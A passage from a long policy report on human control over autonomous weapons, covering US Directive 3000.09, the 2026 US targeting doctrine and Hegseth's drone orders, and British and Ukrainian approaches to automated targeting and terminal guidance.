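The Pentagon still does some long-range planning. Hegseth also announced Project Meridian, which is to map the future of warfare, identify gaps and propose solutions, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. The project's report is due on 28 January 2027. Its purpose is similar to a roadmap's, but its leaders come from outside the department: Elon Musk of SpaceX, Anduril founder Palmer Luckey, and former House speaker Newt Gingrich. The roadmaps were meant to influence what companies developed, whereas Luckey, whose company sells drones to the Pentagon, will help to identify the Pentagon's gaps.

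### What the orders leave out about human control

Hegseth's seven-page June memorandum does not mention human control over the use of force or Directive 3000.09. The Department of War's policy office remains in charge of policy but must coordinate everything on unmanned systems with the portfolio manager. The manager also sets safety certification standards, which could in principle include how an operator stops a weapon, but Hegseth did not say whether they should.

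The later documents are much the same. Vincent quotes the new command's approved mission, which covers "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", adaptation and "winning the cost exchange", but not who decides to fire. The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role* prints passages from the October letter in which West and Strasiser name two American strengths, a lead in "super intelligence" and experienced sergeants and petty officers. Those passages do not explain how the two would share decisions. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Autonomous Warfare*, a page for companies, lists automatic target recognition among the unit's interests but does not address the question either.

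Replicator's leaders insisted that people would always be in control, Bajak reported, but outside experts expected faster data processing and communication between machines to reduce people to supervisors, especially in swarms. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

The department's rules on autonomous weapons still apply to whatever the portfolio manager buys, and it is not unusual for an order about buying drones to leave out weapons policy. But in 2011 the roadmap planners, who could not buy robots themselves, told industry that people would continue to choose the targets. The officials who can now redirect billions have given companies no comparable guidance in these documents.

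How armed forces plan to choose drones could affect how much autonomy they buy. If they judge competing drones by targets hit per hour, a drone that waits for an operator's approval will tend to lose to one that doesn't. Commanders may push for more human control, since few would want a weapon they can't call off near their own troops.

Trials also tend to miss rare mistakes. Suppose a drone's software mistakes a bus for a military truck once in every thousand attacks. In a competition with 50 attacks, there is a 95% chance that the mistake never appears and the drone gets a perfect score. An operator who checks each target might catch the mistake, but if it never appears in the competition, the operator only slows the drone down.

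## What do US weapons policy and targeting doctrine require of the human?

US policy requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the Pentagon has not formally defined. It does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must also approve some weapons that select their own targets, once before development and again before use. The military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, now describes a future in which AI starts actions and people monitor them.

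### How the directive sorts weapons

The policy is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, signed the original in November 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It has no numbered levels of autonomy. The department sorts weapons by who selects the target (pp. 21-23):

| Class | Who selects the target | What the operator does after activation |
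|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Keeps the decision to select each target or specific group |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Can step in and end an attack before "unacceptable levels of damage" |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Nothing further, unless the design allows it |

An operator-supervised weapon is still an autonomous weapon, so adding a stop button does not make an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the line between the two classes falls between steps 5 and 6, where the machine no longer needs approval to act.

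A semi-autonomous weapon's software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, and time the shot. The directive sets no minimum time for the operator's decision, and neither do the 2011 roadmap's four autonomy levels.

The operator can also select a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but selecting a type of target does not count. A missile that an operator sends after "those six tanks" is semi-autonomous, while an identical missile sent after "any tank in that valley" is autonomous.

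Homing missiles that lock on after launch are a borderline case, because nobody confirms the target once the missile is in the air. The Defense Department treats them as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that the missile will detect only the targets the operator selected. Their classification therefore depends partly on where and when the crew fires.

The original definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted in 2012, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 version has only "operator". The change probably means little, even though "operator" alone could seem to include software, because the department defines an operator as "a person" on page 22.

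### What counts as human judgment

Under the directive, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment (p. 3). "Levels" does not refer to a scale. Tan (2026) recalls in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that American diplomats at the United Nations described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates.

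The surrounding rules are more concrete. A weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Its controls must show which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's, and provide a clear way to switch functions on and off. The services must certify that operators are trained to use the weapon, and everyone who orders or operates it must do so with "appropriate care" and within the law of war.

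None of this puts a person in the loop for each shot. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that rewrote the policy, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that his office intentionally left the words "human in the loop" out of the directive. He wants officials to stop using the loop terms altogether, because they suggest continuous supervision that even ordinary guided weapons do not have.

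One of Horowitz's examples is a future air-to-air missile fired where radio links do not work. A commander has authorised the use of force, and an operator launches the missile. It then searches for a target using image-recognition software, and nobody can recall it. Horowitz counts both the authorisation and the launch as human judgment.

Horowitz's harder example is a later generation of the Air Force's robot wingmen, permitted to attack enemy bombers. A commander approves the mission, and the aircraft find the bombers and fire. In his view, the commander's approval is the human judgment, and the commander is accountable for what follows.

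Horowitz is a good authority on what the drafters meant, and the text supports his reading. But if one decision can cover a whole mission, the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" excludes very little by itself. The limits on time and area, the testing and the legal review impose most of the restrictions. If a commander sends out the wingmen at noon and one of them shoots down an aircraft at two o'clock, the commander has made no judgment about that particular aircraft. Its selection as a target depended largely on the software and the tests the software had passed.

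Campaigners against autonomous weapons want "meaningful human control" instead. Horowitz says the US government has consistently opposed that phrase because many existing weapons would not meet it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, though it accepted that the department was serious about having rules.

Nuclear weapons are the exception. In its 2022 nuclear policy, which Horowitz quotes, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

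### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive's main procedural requirement is the senior review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Before the weapon is fielded, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition (pp. 4-5).

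At the development stage, the reviewers check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that testing plans and a preliminary legal review exist. At the fielding stage, they also require demonstrations. For instance, testers must have shown that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways (p. 16). The department asks for a low risk of unintended attacks, and it notes that zero risk would mean never attacking anything (p. 22).

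Four kinds of weapon do not need this review (p. 5):

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and crewless vessels
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, as a radar jammer would

Both defensive exemptions apply only when the targets are equipment, so a base-defence gun that selected people climbing the fence as targets would need the review. In 2011 the department said it needed supervised automatic defences to protect crewed ships and installations. The exemptions now also cover weapons that protect uncrewed machines.

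The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions, unarmed drones or cyber weapons. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive.

The review also does not cover research. A laboratory can build a drone that selects its own targets and test it on a range without the three officials' approval, because formal development comes later. But the department's definition of fielding includes prototypes in operational use (p. 22), so if a unit took an experimental autonomous weapon into battle, as Project Agincourt's planners might want, the weapon would apparently need approval first. In an urgent case, the deputy defense secretary can waive the review (p. 17), but the waiver does not cover the basic requirement for human judgment.

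It is hard to tell how strict the review is. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service found that no weapon was known to have gone through it, according to Human Rights Watch. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, program managers avoided designs that would trigger it, or reviews took place in secret.

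Horowitz thinks misunderstanding is part of the explanation, since many people in the Pentagon believed the 2012 directive banned autonomous weapons. Neither the directive nor its revision bans any. He described the revision to Breaking Defense at the time as "not a major policy change". The text grew from 15 pages to 24 (Breaking Defense, 2023), mostly through the addition of ethical principles, a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs the review, and a working group to help with it.

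Program offices also may not follow the rules they have. The directive requires AI in weapons to comply with the department's ethical principles and its strategy for "responsible AI". In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most had taken at least first steps. But four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches these tenets had filled three of its ten positions.

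The sample is small, and it includes some early-stage projects and some surveillance and planning tools that are not weapons. Still, an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval must have a monitoring plan before it can be fielded (p. 16), and an official who does not know whether there will be a plan is not close to meeting that requirement.

### Three weapons under the directive

The table applies the directive to an armed drone, a ship's gun and a loitering munition, which is a small flying weapon that circles until it finds a target. The last column gives each weapon's probable autonomy level for engagement decisions under the 2011 roadmap.

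| Weapon | Who selects the target | Class | Senior review | 2011 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that fires when its operator approves | Operator | Semi-autonomous | No | 1 |
| Ship's gun in supervised automatic mode | Gun | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, because it defends a crewed ship | 3 |
| Loitering munition that picks its own target | Munition | Autonomous | Yes, twice | 4, or 3 with a supervisor |

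The truck-hunting drone's software flags a truck, but the operator selects it as the target, so the drone is semi-autonomous and needs only the ordinary tests and legal checks. The same is true of the robot wingman that fired a missile in July 2026 after a person on the ground gave the order. If the Air Force added a mode in which the wingman chose targets itself, the aircraft would need the senior review even if pilots seldom used that mode.

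The Phalanx gun is an autonomous weapon in automatic mode because it selects and fires at incoming missiles itself. According to Horowitz, the operator normally controls it directly and switches to automatic mode when there are more threats than a person can handle. The operator then exercises judgment only in deciding whether to turn that mode on and whether to leave it on. The Navy has used the Phalanx since 1980, recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

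Suppose a soldier launches the loitering munition with an instruction to attack any rocket launcher within a ten-kilometre square. The soldier has chosen only a type of target, so the munition selects the individual target, which makes it autonomous. A link that let the soldier call off the attack would make it operator-supervised, but it would still need the review because it searches for targets to attack rather than defending anything. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System would also have been operator-supervised and needed the review after the Pentagon gave its controller the power to abort.

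The gun and the munition both select their own targets. The rules treat them differently because of their purpose, which a numbered scale of autonomy would not measure. The gun destroys missiles already flying at the ship, while the munition searches for targets, possibly in places where a civilian lorry resembles a launcher.

The roadmaps left open whether a drone that has lost its radio link may attack a missile launcher that it then recognises but no person has seen. Under the directive, the drone may not attack if it is approved only as a semi-autonomous weapon. It may attack if senior officials have approved it as an autonomous weapon for that kind of target and mission. Commanders cannot decide on their own to use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one, because the directive forbids them to use a weapon outside its exemption without specific approval (p. 12).

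### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and to have it reviewed every year. According to Horowitz, Pentagon rules had previously called for a review every ten years.

The deadline was 3 September, but in early December the 2023 version was still the latest available to the public. The department may have issued an update without publishing it, although it put the 2023 version on a public website. What an update would change is unknown.

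In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump asked only in general terms for an update that keeps up with AI and ensures "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment". It does require AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop could meet that definition, and perhaps someone who corrects the software after a bad strike could too.

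Some of the language about command may be aimed at companies more than at machines. Trump also ordered that no supplier should be able to disable an AI system the forces depend on. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had clashed with the AI company Anthropic, which refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Pentagon's response as unprecedented coercion of a major American technology firm.

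Congress may write its own version. The defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would put the senior review and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, so that a defense secretary could no longer drop them by reissuing a directive. As Liang reports, it would also spell out what human judgment needs:

- supervision by a human operator
- a way to intervene or end the attack
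- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target

This is noticeably stricter than the directive. Horowitz's future missile, which nobody can recall after launch, might not be allowed. The bill would also forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version would mostly require the Pentagon to update the directive and take such issues into account.

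War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reported in October that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate bill in protest at the war with Iran, although the House had narrowly passed its version in July. The Senate bill's language may well return, because Democrats won both chambers in November. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that much of this language draws on, is in line to chair the committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

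### The case for clearer definitions

In July, during the 90-day period, Noah Tan argued for keeping the directive's definitions but making them clearer. He was concerned that soldiers, companies, members of Congress and foreign governments use the same words for different things, and so cannot tell what they are agreeing to.

Tan's best example concerns the "specific target group". A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. May the drones search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation?

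The difficulty grows quickly with time. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel ten kilometres in 20 minutes, so the original tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, which may also contain other tanks. A drone that attacks any tank it finds there is in effect attacking a type of target, which would make it an autonomous weapon even though the operator launched it as a semi-autonomous one.

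The directive partly answers this by requiring a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area to break off or ask the operator. But the commander may have set a large area, and the definitions do not explain when a scattered group stops being the group the operator selected. Tan wants the department to settle such cases in advance, partly because it is otherwise unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

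Tan also thinks the definitions focus too much on the individual weapon. Scale AI, an American AI company, has promoted "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out multi-step tasks and offer commanders courses of action. Tan cannot tell where this would fit in the directive, and the problem seems real. The directive does not cover unarmed drones or software that is not a weapon system. Suppose an unarmed drone finds a truck, a planning program chooses it for attack, and an armed drone receives the coordinates and fires. No person has selected the truck, yet an inspector looking at each part separately might not find an autonomous weapon.

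Officials could avoid that result by treating the whole network as one weapon system. The directive already covers "networked defense", in which the weapon is not at the base it protects (p. 5), and an update could extend this to attack.

A new American definition of an autonomous weapon would make it harder to compare policies, at least for a few years. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call the directive's definition the most commonly cited one and note that other countries have adopted similar wording. This is a good reason to keep the existing definitions and clarify them with examples, which would be much less disruptive.

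### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine is the US armed forces' official procedure for deciding what to attack. The Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing it. The text is unclassified but not public, and the newest public edition dates from 2018. Public knowledge of the revision comes from Bloomberg News, which reviewed the text and reported on it in June in an article that NDTV republished.

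A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person starts each action. It envisions a move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

"Actions" could refer to many steps in targeting, which includes collecting and checking intelligence, matching weapons to targets, attacking and assessing the damage. Software that orders a satellite to take another picture has started an action, and few people would object to that. It is unclear from the passages Bloomberg quotes whether the monitored actions include firing, but the sentence about completely autonomous systems is harder to interpret as referring only to steps as harmless as taking a picture.

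"Monitoring" is also weaker than the directive's wording. An operator who supervises an autonomous weapon must be able to end its attack in time, whereas a person can monitor an attack without any means of stopping it. (Whether monitoring amounts to deciding, even with a stop button, is a separate problem.)

The doctrine warns that relying on AI alone poses "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires clear ethical guidelines, which Bloomberg reports it does not supply. It tells forces to avoid depending too heavily on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on the history of automated targeting adds that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area and for obeying the law of war, whatever tools they use. The revision also says more about reducing harm to civilians.

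A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing the present and the doctrine's new chapter describes the future, so the two are consistent. The official also did not promise that a person would approve each shot. A commander's decision to launch an operation is a "critical operational decision", and Horowitz would say that a person always makes it, even when the weapon then picks the target.

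The part about selecting and striking is firmer, and close to the denial that Tan, a month later, thought the department had never made. Taken literally, it is hard to reconcile with the Phalanx gun, unless the official did not count its software as AI.

The new chapter does not by itself authorise anything. The directive requires the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to write doctrine for these weapons "in accordance with this directive" (p. 12), so a weapon that starts its own attacks would still need the senior review unless it was exempt. Doctrine has a slower effect, through the staff officers who learn it and plan with it. A force that expects AI to start actions will probably ask for machines that can do so.

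### Did the roadmaps influence policy and doctrine?

The doctrine's new chapter reads much like the Air Force's 2009 Flight Plan, in which people were to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

| | Flight Plan (2009) | Joint targeting doctrine (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Air Force drones | Targeting by all the services |
| Person's changing role | From approving actions to monitoring how machines carry out certain decisions | From starting actions to monitoring actions that AI starts |
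| Furthest step | Combat decisions "without necessarily requiring human input" | "Completely autonomous systems", which speed may require |
| Main reason | A faster decision cycle | Faster war and rivals' use of AI |
| Condition | Leaders first resolve legal and ethical questions | Clear ethical guidelines, still to come |
| Date | Automatic target engagement in fiscal 2025-2047 | None in the published quotations |

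The 2009 and 2026 documents are strikingly similar. Both forecast that the human will move to a monitoring role, and both leave the ethical rules to others. The main difference is that what one service hoped for its drones in 2009 now appears in guidance for the whole force.

The shared vocabulary is weak evidence that the Flight Plan influenced the doctrine, because military writers had widely used the loop terms for years. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision drew on exercises, wargames and an assessment of the future security environment, and did not mention a roadmap. A feature found only in the roadmaps, such as the four autonomy levels of 2011, would be stronger evidence, but Bloomberg's account mentions none.

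Air Force and Army manuals could also show the roadmaps' influence. Such manuals usually list their references, so an entry for a roadmap would at least prove that the writers had consulted it, though not that they took their view of human control from it.

The evidence that the roadmaps influenced the directive is slightly better, but it rests mostly on timing. The department issued the directive three years after the Air Force asked leaders in its Flight Plan to answer the legal and ethical questions, and the directive dealt with many of them. The request may have helped to put the matter on the agenda. But the 2023 version of the directive mentions no unmanned-systems roadmap, and it comes from the Pentagon's policy office, while the joint roadmaps came mostly from the office that bought weapons. The only clear reference between them is in the FY2013-2038 roadmap, which refers to the directive.

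More likely, the planners, the policy office and the Joint Staff were all responding to the same pressures: faster weapons, enemies who could jam radio links, and more data than people could examine. Horowitz gives the war in Ukraine and advances in AI as reasons for the 2023 update, and the doctrine cites speed and rivals' AI. Officers facing those pressures would probably have arrived at "human monitoring" even if nobody had published a roadmap.

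## What do other countries' plans say about human control?

Other governments plan to automate much the same tasks as the Pentagon: flying, finding targets and guiding a weapon in its final seconds. Most also promise that people will stay in control, but they mean different things by it. Britain promises human involvement appropriate to the context, and China says a person must be able to suspend the weapon at any time. Russia leaves each state to decide what control means. Ukraine says a person decides on each strike, but enemy jamming makes that difficult.

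None of these countries has published a series of plans as long as the American one. The best official sources are British doctrine and spending plans, Ukrainian announcements, Chinese and Russian statements at the United Nations, and an Indian list of equipment. Much of what outsiders know about Chinese and Russian forces comes only from the press or analysts.

### Britain's demanding definition

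For years, Britain defined machine autonomy unusually strictly. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a discussion note that looked ahead to 2030, an autonomous aircraft had to understand "higher level intent and direction" and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. The planners expected such machines to be, in effect, self-aware. A machine that followed rules people had set in advance was only automated, however complicated the rules were.

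If an officer ordered a machine to stop the enemy from reinforcing a village, the machine would have to understand the purpose of the order to be autonomous in the British sense. It might, for example, identify that the only road crosses a weak bridge and block the bridge without attacking anyone. A loitering munition that searches a ten-kilometre square and destroys any rocket launcher it finds does not understand why the launchers should be destroyed, so it would be automated under the British definition. It would be autonomous under the US directive because it selects and engages its own targets.

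| Weapon | Under the US directive | Under the earlier British definition |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode, firing at incoming missiles | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | Automated |
| Loitering munition that picks its own launcher | Autonomous | Automated |
| Machine that works out how to achieve a commander's purpose, and attacks | Autonomous | Autonomous |

(These placements are readings of the two definitions, not official rulings.)

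The definition mattered because the UK Ministry of Defence based a promise on it. The ministry wrote in its 2017 doctrine, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Only the weapon in the last row of the table would have broken that promise, and nobody could build one, so the ministry gave up nothing. It could keep the Phalanx gun, which POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, lists among British defences, and it could have bought the loitering munition too.

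In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to Parliament, Tom Watts argues that the British definition set a very high and possibly unattainable technical bar, and that it differed from the definitions many other states used. If Britain and one of those states both promised to renounce autonomous weapons, they would be renouncing different things.

The British group Article 36, which campaigns for rules on autonomous weapons, reported in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* that the ministry had acknowledged in its 2017 doctrine that its definition differed from other countries'. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI told the government to bring the definition into line with theirs.

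The ministry also promised in the same doctrine that people would always control the operation of British weapons. This promise covered the gun and the munition as well, so it limited what Britain could field more than the first promise did. But the ministry did not define "control", so switching a gun to automatic mode could count.

### How the definition loosened

The next document was the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), a concept note on how the armed forces could gain an advantage by combining people with robots and AI. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) welcomed the note as a sign of flexibility over the definition, and credited this to pressure from campaigners and members of parliament.

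The ministry was still careful with the word "autonomous" in the 2018 note, where RAS stood for "remote and automated systems". In the British Army (2022) plan for such machines, which looked ahead to 2035, RAS stood for "robotics and autonomous systems". The army was using "autonomous" as most other people did, although the machines still could not understand their commanders' intentions.

The ministry later withdrew the 2017 doctrine and replaced it with a general publication on air power. Its current policy, from 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Like the US directive, this policy is based on what a weapon does, and no longer on what the machine understands.

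Britain also renewed its promise in 2024, telling the United Nations that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. This time it defined them as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability.

Under the old definition, the promise was easy to keep because almost no machine was clever enough to be autonomous. The new promise is easy to keep because the ministry itself judges whether a weapon meets the new definition of fully autonomous, which requires that the human involvement is inappropriate or that nobody is responsible. If the ministry decides that launching the loitering munition is enough human involvement over an empty desert, the munition isn't fully autonomous there, though it might be over a town. This distinction is more sensible than self-awareness because it depends on the danger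 to people, but it is much harder for an outsider to check.

In 2024 the British government rejected another Lords committee's request for an official definition of autonomous weapons. Officials also describe the policy in more than one way. In its briefing on targeting, POST calls it "meaningful human control", the phrase American officials oppose.

### What Britain plans to automate

The UK's 2025 Strategic Defence Review recommended that the forces make a shift towards autonomy an immediate priority, according to the UK government's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*. A year later, the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) set dates and, unlike an American roadmap, allocated funds, with more than £5 billion for autonomous systems over four years.

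Britain's target dates are nearer than most American ones. The Royal Navy aims to have its first large autonomous vessels by 2030, including extra-large uncrewed submarines and a missile-carrying prototype. It wants crewed ships to act as the "central brain" for uncrewed missile and radar vessels in the early 2030s. The UK government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces* also includes plans for up to 24 armed drones to fly with Apache helicopters by 2030, and a demonstrator of a robot wingman for fighter jets by about the same year.

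The Apache drones show that the word "autonomous" is now a poor guide to how much control humans keep. In a press release carried in Joint Forces News' *British Army Project NYX Drone Investment* (2026), the ministry said the drones would be "fully autonomous" but that a human would make all decisions that result in the use of weapons. The UK government's *Futuristic helicopter drones programme advances* describes the arrangement as "command rather than control". The helicopter crew sets the mission and its limits, and the drone decides how to fly it. These drones largely match the robot wingman described in the Pentagon's FY2017-2042 roadmap, though the Pentagon would not have called them fully autonomous.

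The largest shift in decisions may come from software on the ground. The UK's Digital Targeting Web is a set of linked systems that will connect sensors, the people who make decisions, and weapons. Noah Sylvia reports in *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, that the government promised a basic version in 2026 and a working web in 2027. The investment plan schedules full capability for between 2030 and 2035.

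POST gives an example of how it could work:

1. A ground radar detects a suspected enemy tank.
2. The system tells a commander that a reconnaissance drone is nearby.
3. The drone confirms where the tank is.
4. The system matches the tank to the best weapon in range, which could be a friendly tank, an armed drone or artillery.

The software finds the target, arranges the check and proposes the weapon. Presumably the commander then orders the shot, as people do in POST's other example, where headquarters staff confirm that drones are approaching a base and send a jet to shoot them down.

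In its *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), the UK Ministry of Defence tells companies that the software must automatically identify targets from every available source and present them to users. One of the ministry's principles is "Assume automation; prove trust", and it wants humans to "remain in the loop, augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions".

Read literally, that last phrase gives the decisions to the machine. The ministry almost certainly meant that AI should support decisions and people should make them, because human operators validate the AI's output in the scenario that follows. But this is the sentence on human control in that part of a specification for targeting software, and a company that followed its wording would build software that makes the decisions itself.

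An early piece of the web, the army's Project Asgard, is already in trials. It helps soldiers find and attack targets at longer range, and the army took a prototype to a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, says the system has a human in the loop. But it also quotes a newspaper report that the system could technically run without human oversight, and that insiders did not rule this out if ethical and legal considerations changed. This is second-hand press reporting, but it would not be surprising if true, because removing a person whose job is to press "approve" usually takes little engineering.

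### The minister's exception

In late May 2026, the Financial Times reported that British ministers were re-examining whether people should always choose the targets. Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, said there must always be a human in the loop, but also "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". His reason was that Britain's adversaries wouldn't care about having one. He added that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. (He may have meant Brimstone, whose radar can search for armoured vehicles after launch.)

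Carns insisted that this was consistent with existing policy, and the wording seems to support him. The 2022 policy requires human involvement that suits the context, but does not require a person to pick each target. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* makes the same point about Western standards in general, describing "appropriate" and "context-dependent" standards as focused on human judgment without mandating strict control over every action.

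So Britain could let a weapon choose targets in exceptional circumstances without changing the wording of its policy, though its practice would change, and so would the public's understanding of the policy. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that no British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions, but that doing so could put heavy pressure on the law governing responsibility and the protection of civilians.

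In February the government had already begun reviewing how it regulates uncrewed and autonomous systems, and in the investment plan it promised new policy frameworks for the responsible use of AI. In August the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement with Ukraine. According to *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026), the agreement lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. British targeting software may therefore be trained on data from a war in which the link between operator and weapon often fails.

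### Ukraine: a decision made before the link fails

Ukraine's defence ministry mostly announces what it is testing and fielding, and it plans months ahead rather than decades. It has mainly automated the last part of an attack, which engineers call terminal guidance. A small strike drone tends to lose its radio link at this stage, when the link is most needed, as it descends behind trees and buildings and nears the enemy's jammers.

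With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone towards the target by video and marks the target on the screen. The software stores the target's appearance, follows it from frame to frame and steers the drone to keep it in the centre. If the pilot's video then breaks up, the drone keeps flying towards the target. Ukrainians call this "last mile" guidance or "pixel lock", according to *Defense Ministry speaks about Ukrainian LITAVR interceptor drone with homing system*, which describes a drone that hunts other drones.

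Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said a human still decides to carry out each strike, but that decision comes shortly before impact. The ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a trial of seven companies' systems. (Brave1 is the government's defence technology programme.) Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, so little can change between the choice of target and the explosion. The ministry also said successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of that year.

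The same division applies to some of the interceptors that protect Ukrainian cities. According to *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the operator selects an incoming attack drone and orders the system to engage. The system then guides the interceptor, identifies the drone, follows it and attacks. This would count as semi-autonomous under the US directive.

Longer flights fit this pattern less well. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) summarises a ministry report on drones that attack supply lines more than 50 kilometres behind the front, where Russian jammers disrupt navigation. Onboard software helps the drones avoid air defences, identify and engage targets, and tell real equipment from decoys. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range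 drone strike system* (2026), the drones navigate by comparing camera images of roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite pictures, and they switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach.

If such a drone lost its link at the front line and flew another 50 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour, half an hour would pass between the last human input and the strike. The operator might have chosen a depot, but could not have chosen the lorry parked there when the drone arrived. It is still defensible to say that a human decided on the strike, because a human launched the drone, but the claim is much weaker than for the drone with 18 seconds to go.

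Press reports describe more autonomy than the ministry does. The Financial Times reported that Ukraine uses the Saker Scout, a drone that searches by itself for infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) says AI-guided drones are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents human control. Neither gives the number of strikes in which drones chose their own targets. The number is probably small, since KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (March 2026) found that AI in Ukraine was still mainly human-in-the-loop.

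In May, two Ukrainian drones accidentally hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times about another theory in the Latvian military, that the drones had been heading for a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, possibly after jamming disrupted them. Nobody has confirmed this publicly, but oil tanks in the two countries look much alike, and a person watching the video might have noticed that the drones were on the wrong side of the border.

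Ukrainian developers do use levels of autonomy. The drone company The Fourth Law counts five:

1. Steering on to a target that the pilot has chosen
2. Dropping bombs
3. Finding and attacking targets
4. Navigating
5. Taking off and landing

Unlike the American planners, the company automates attack functions first, because jamming cuts off the pilot's control at the end of the flight, while a soldier can still launch a cheap drone by hand. A "level 3" drone on this scale can attack by itself but may need a person to launch it.

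This is one company's scale. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has an official set of four levels, but they rank drone pilots rather than the autonomy of the drones (*The Basic Qualification Levels for UAV operators have been finalized*).

### China: intelligent war, and a very narrow ban

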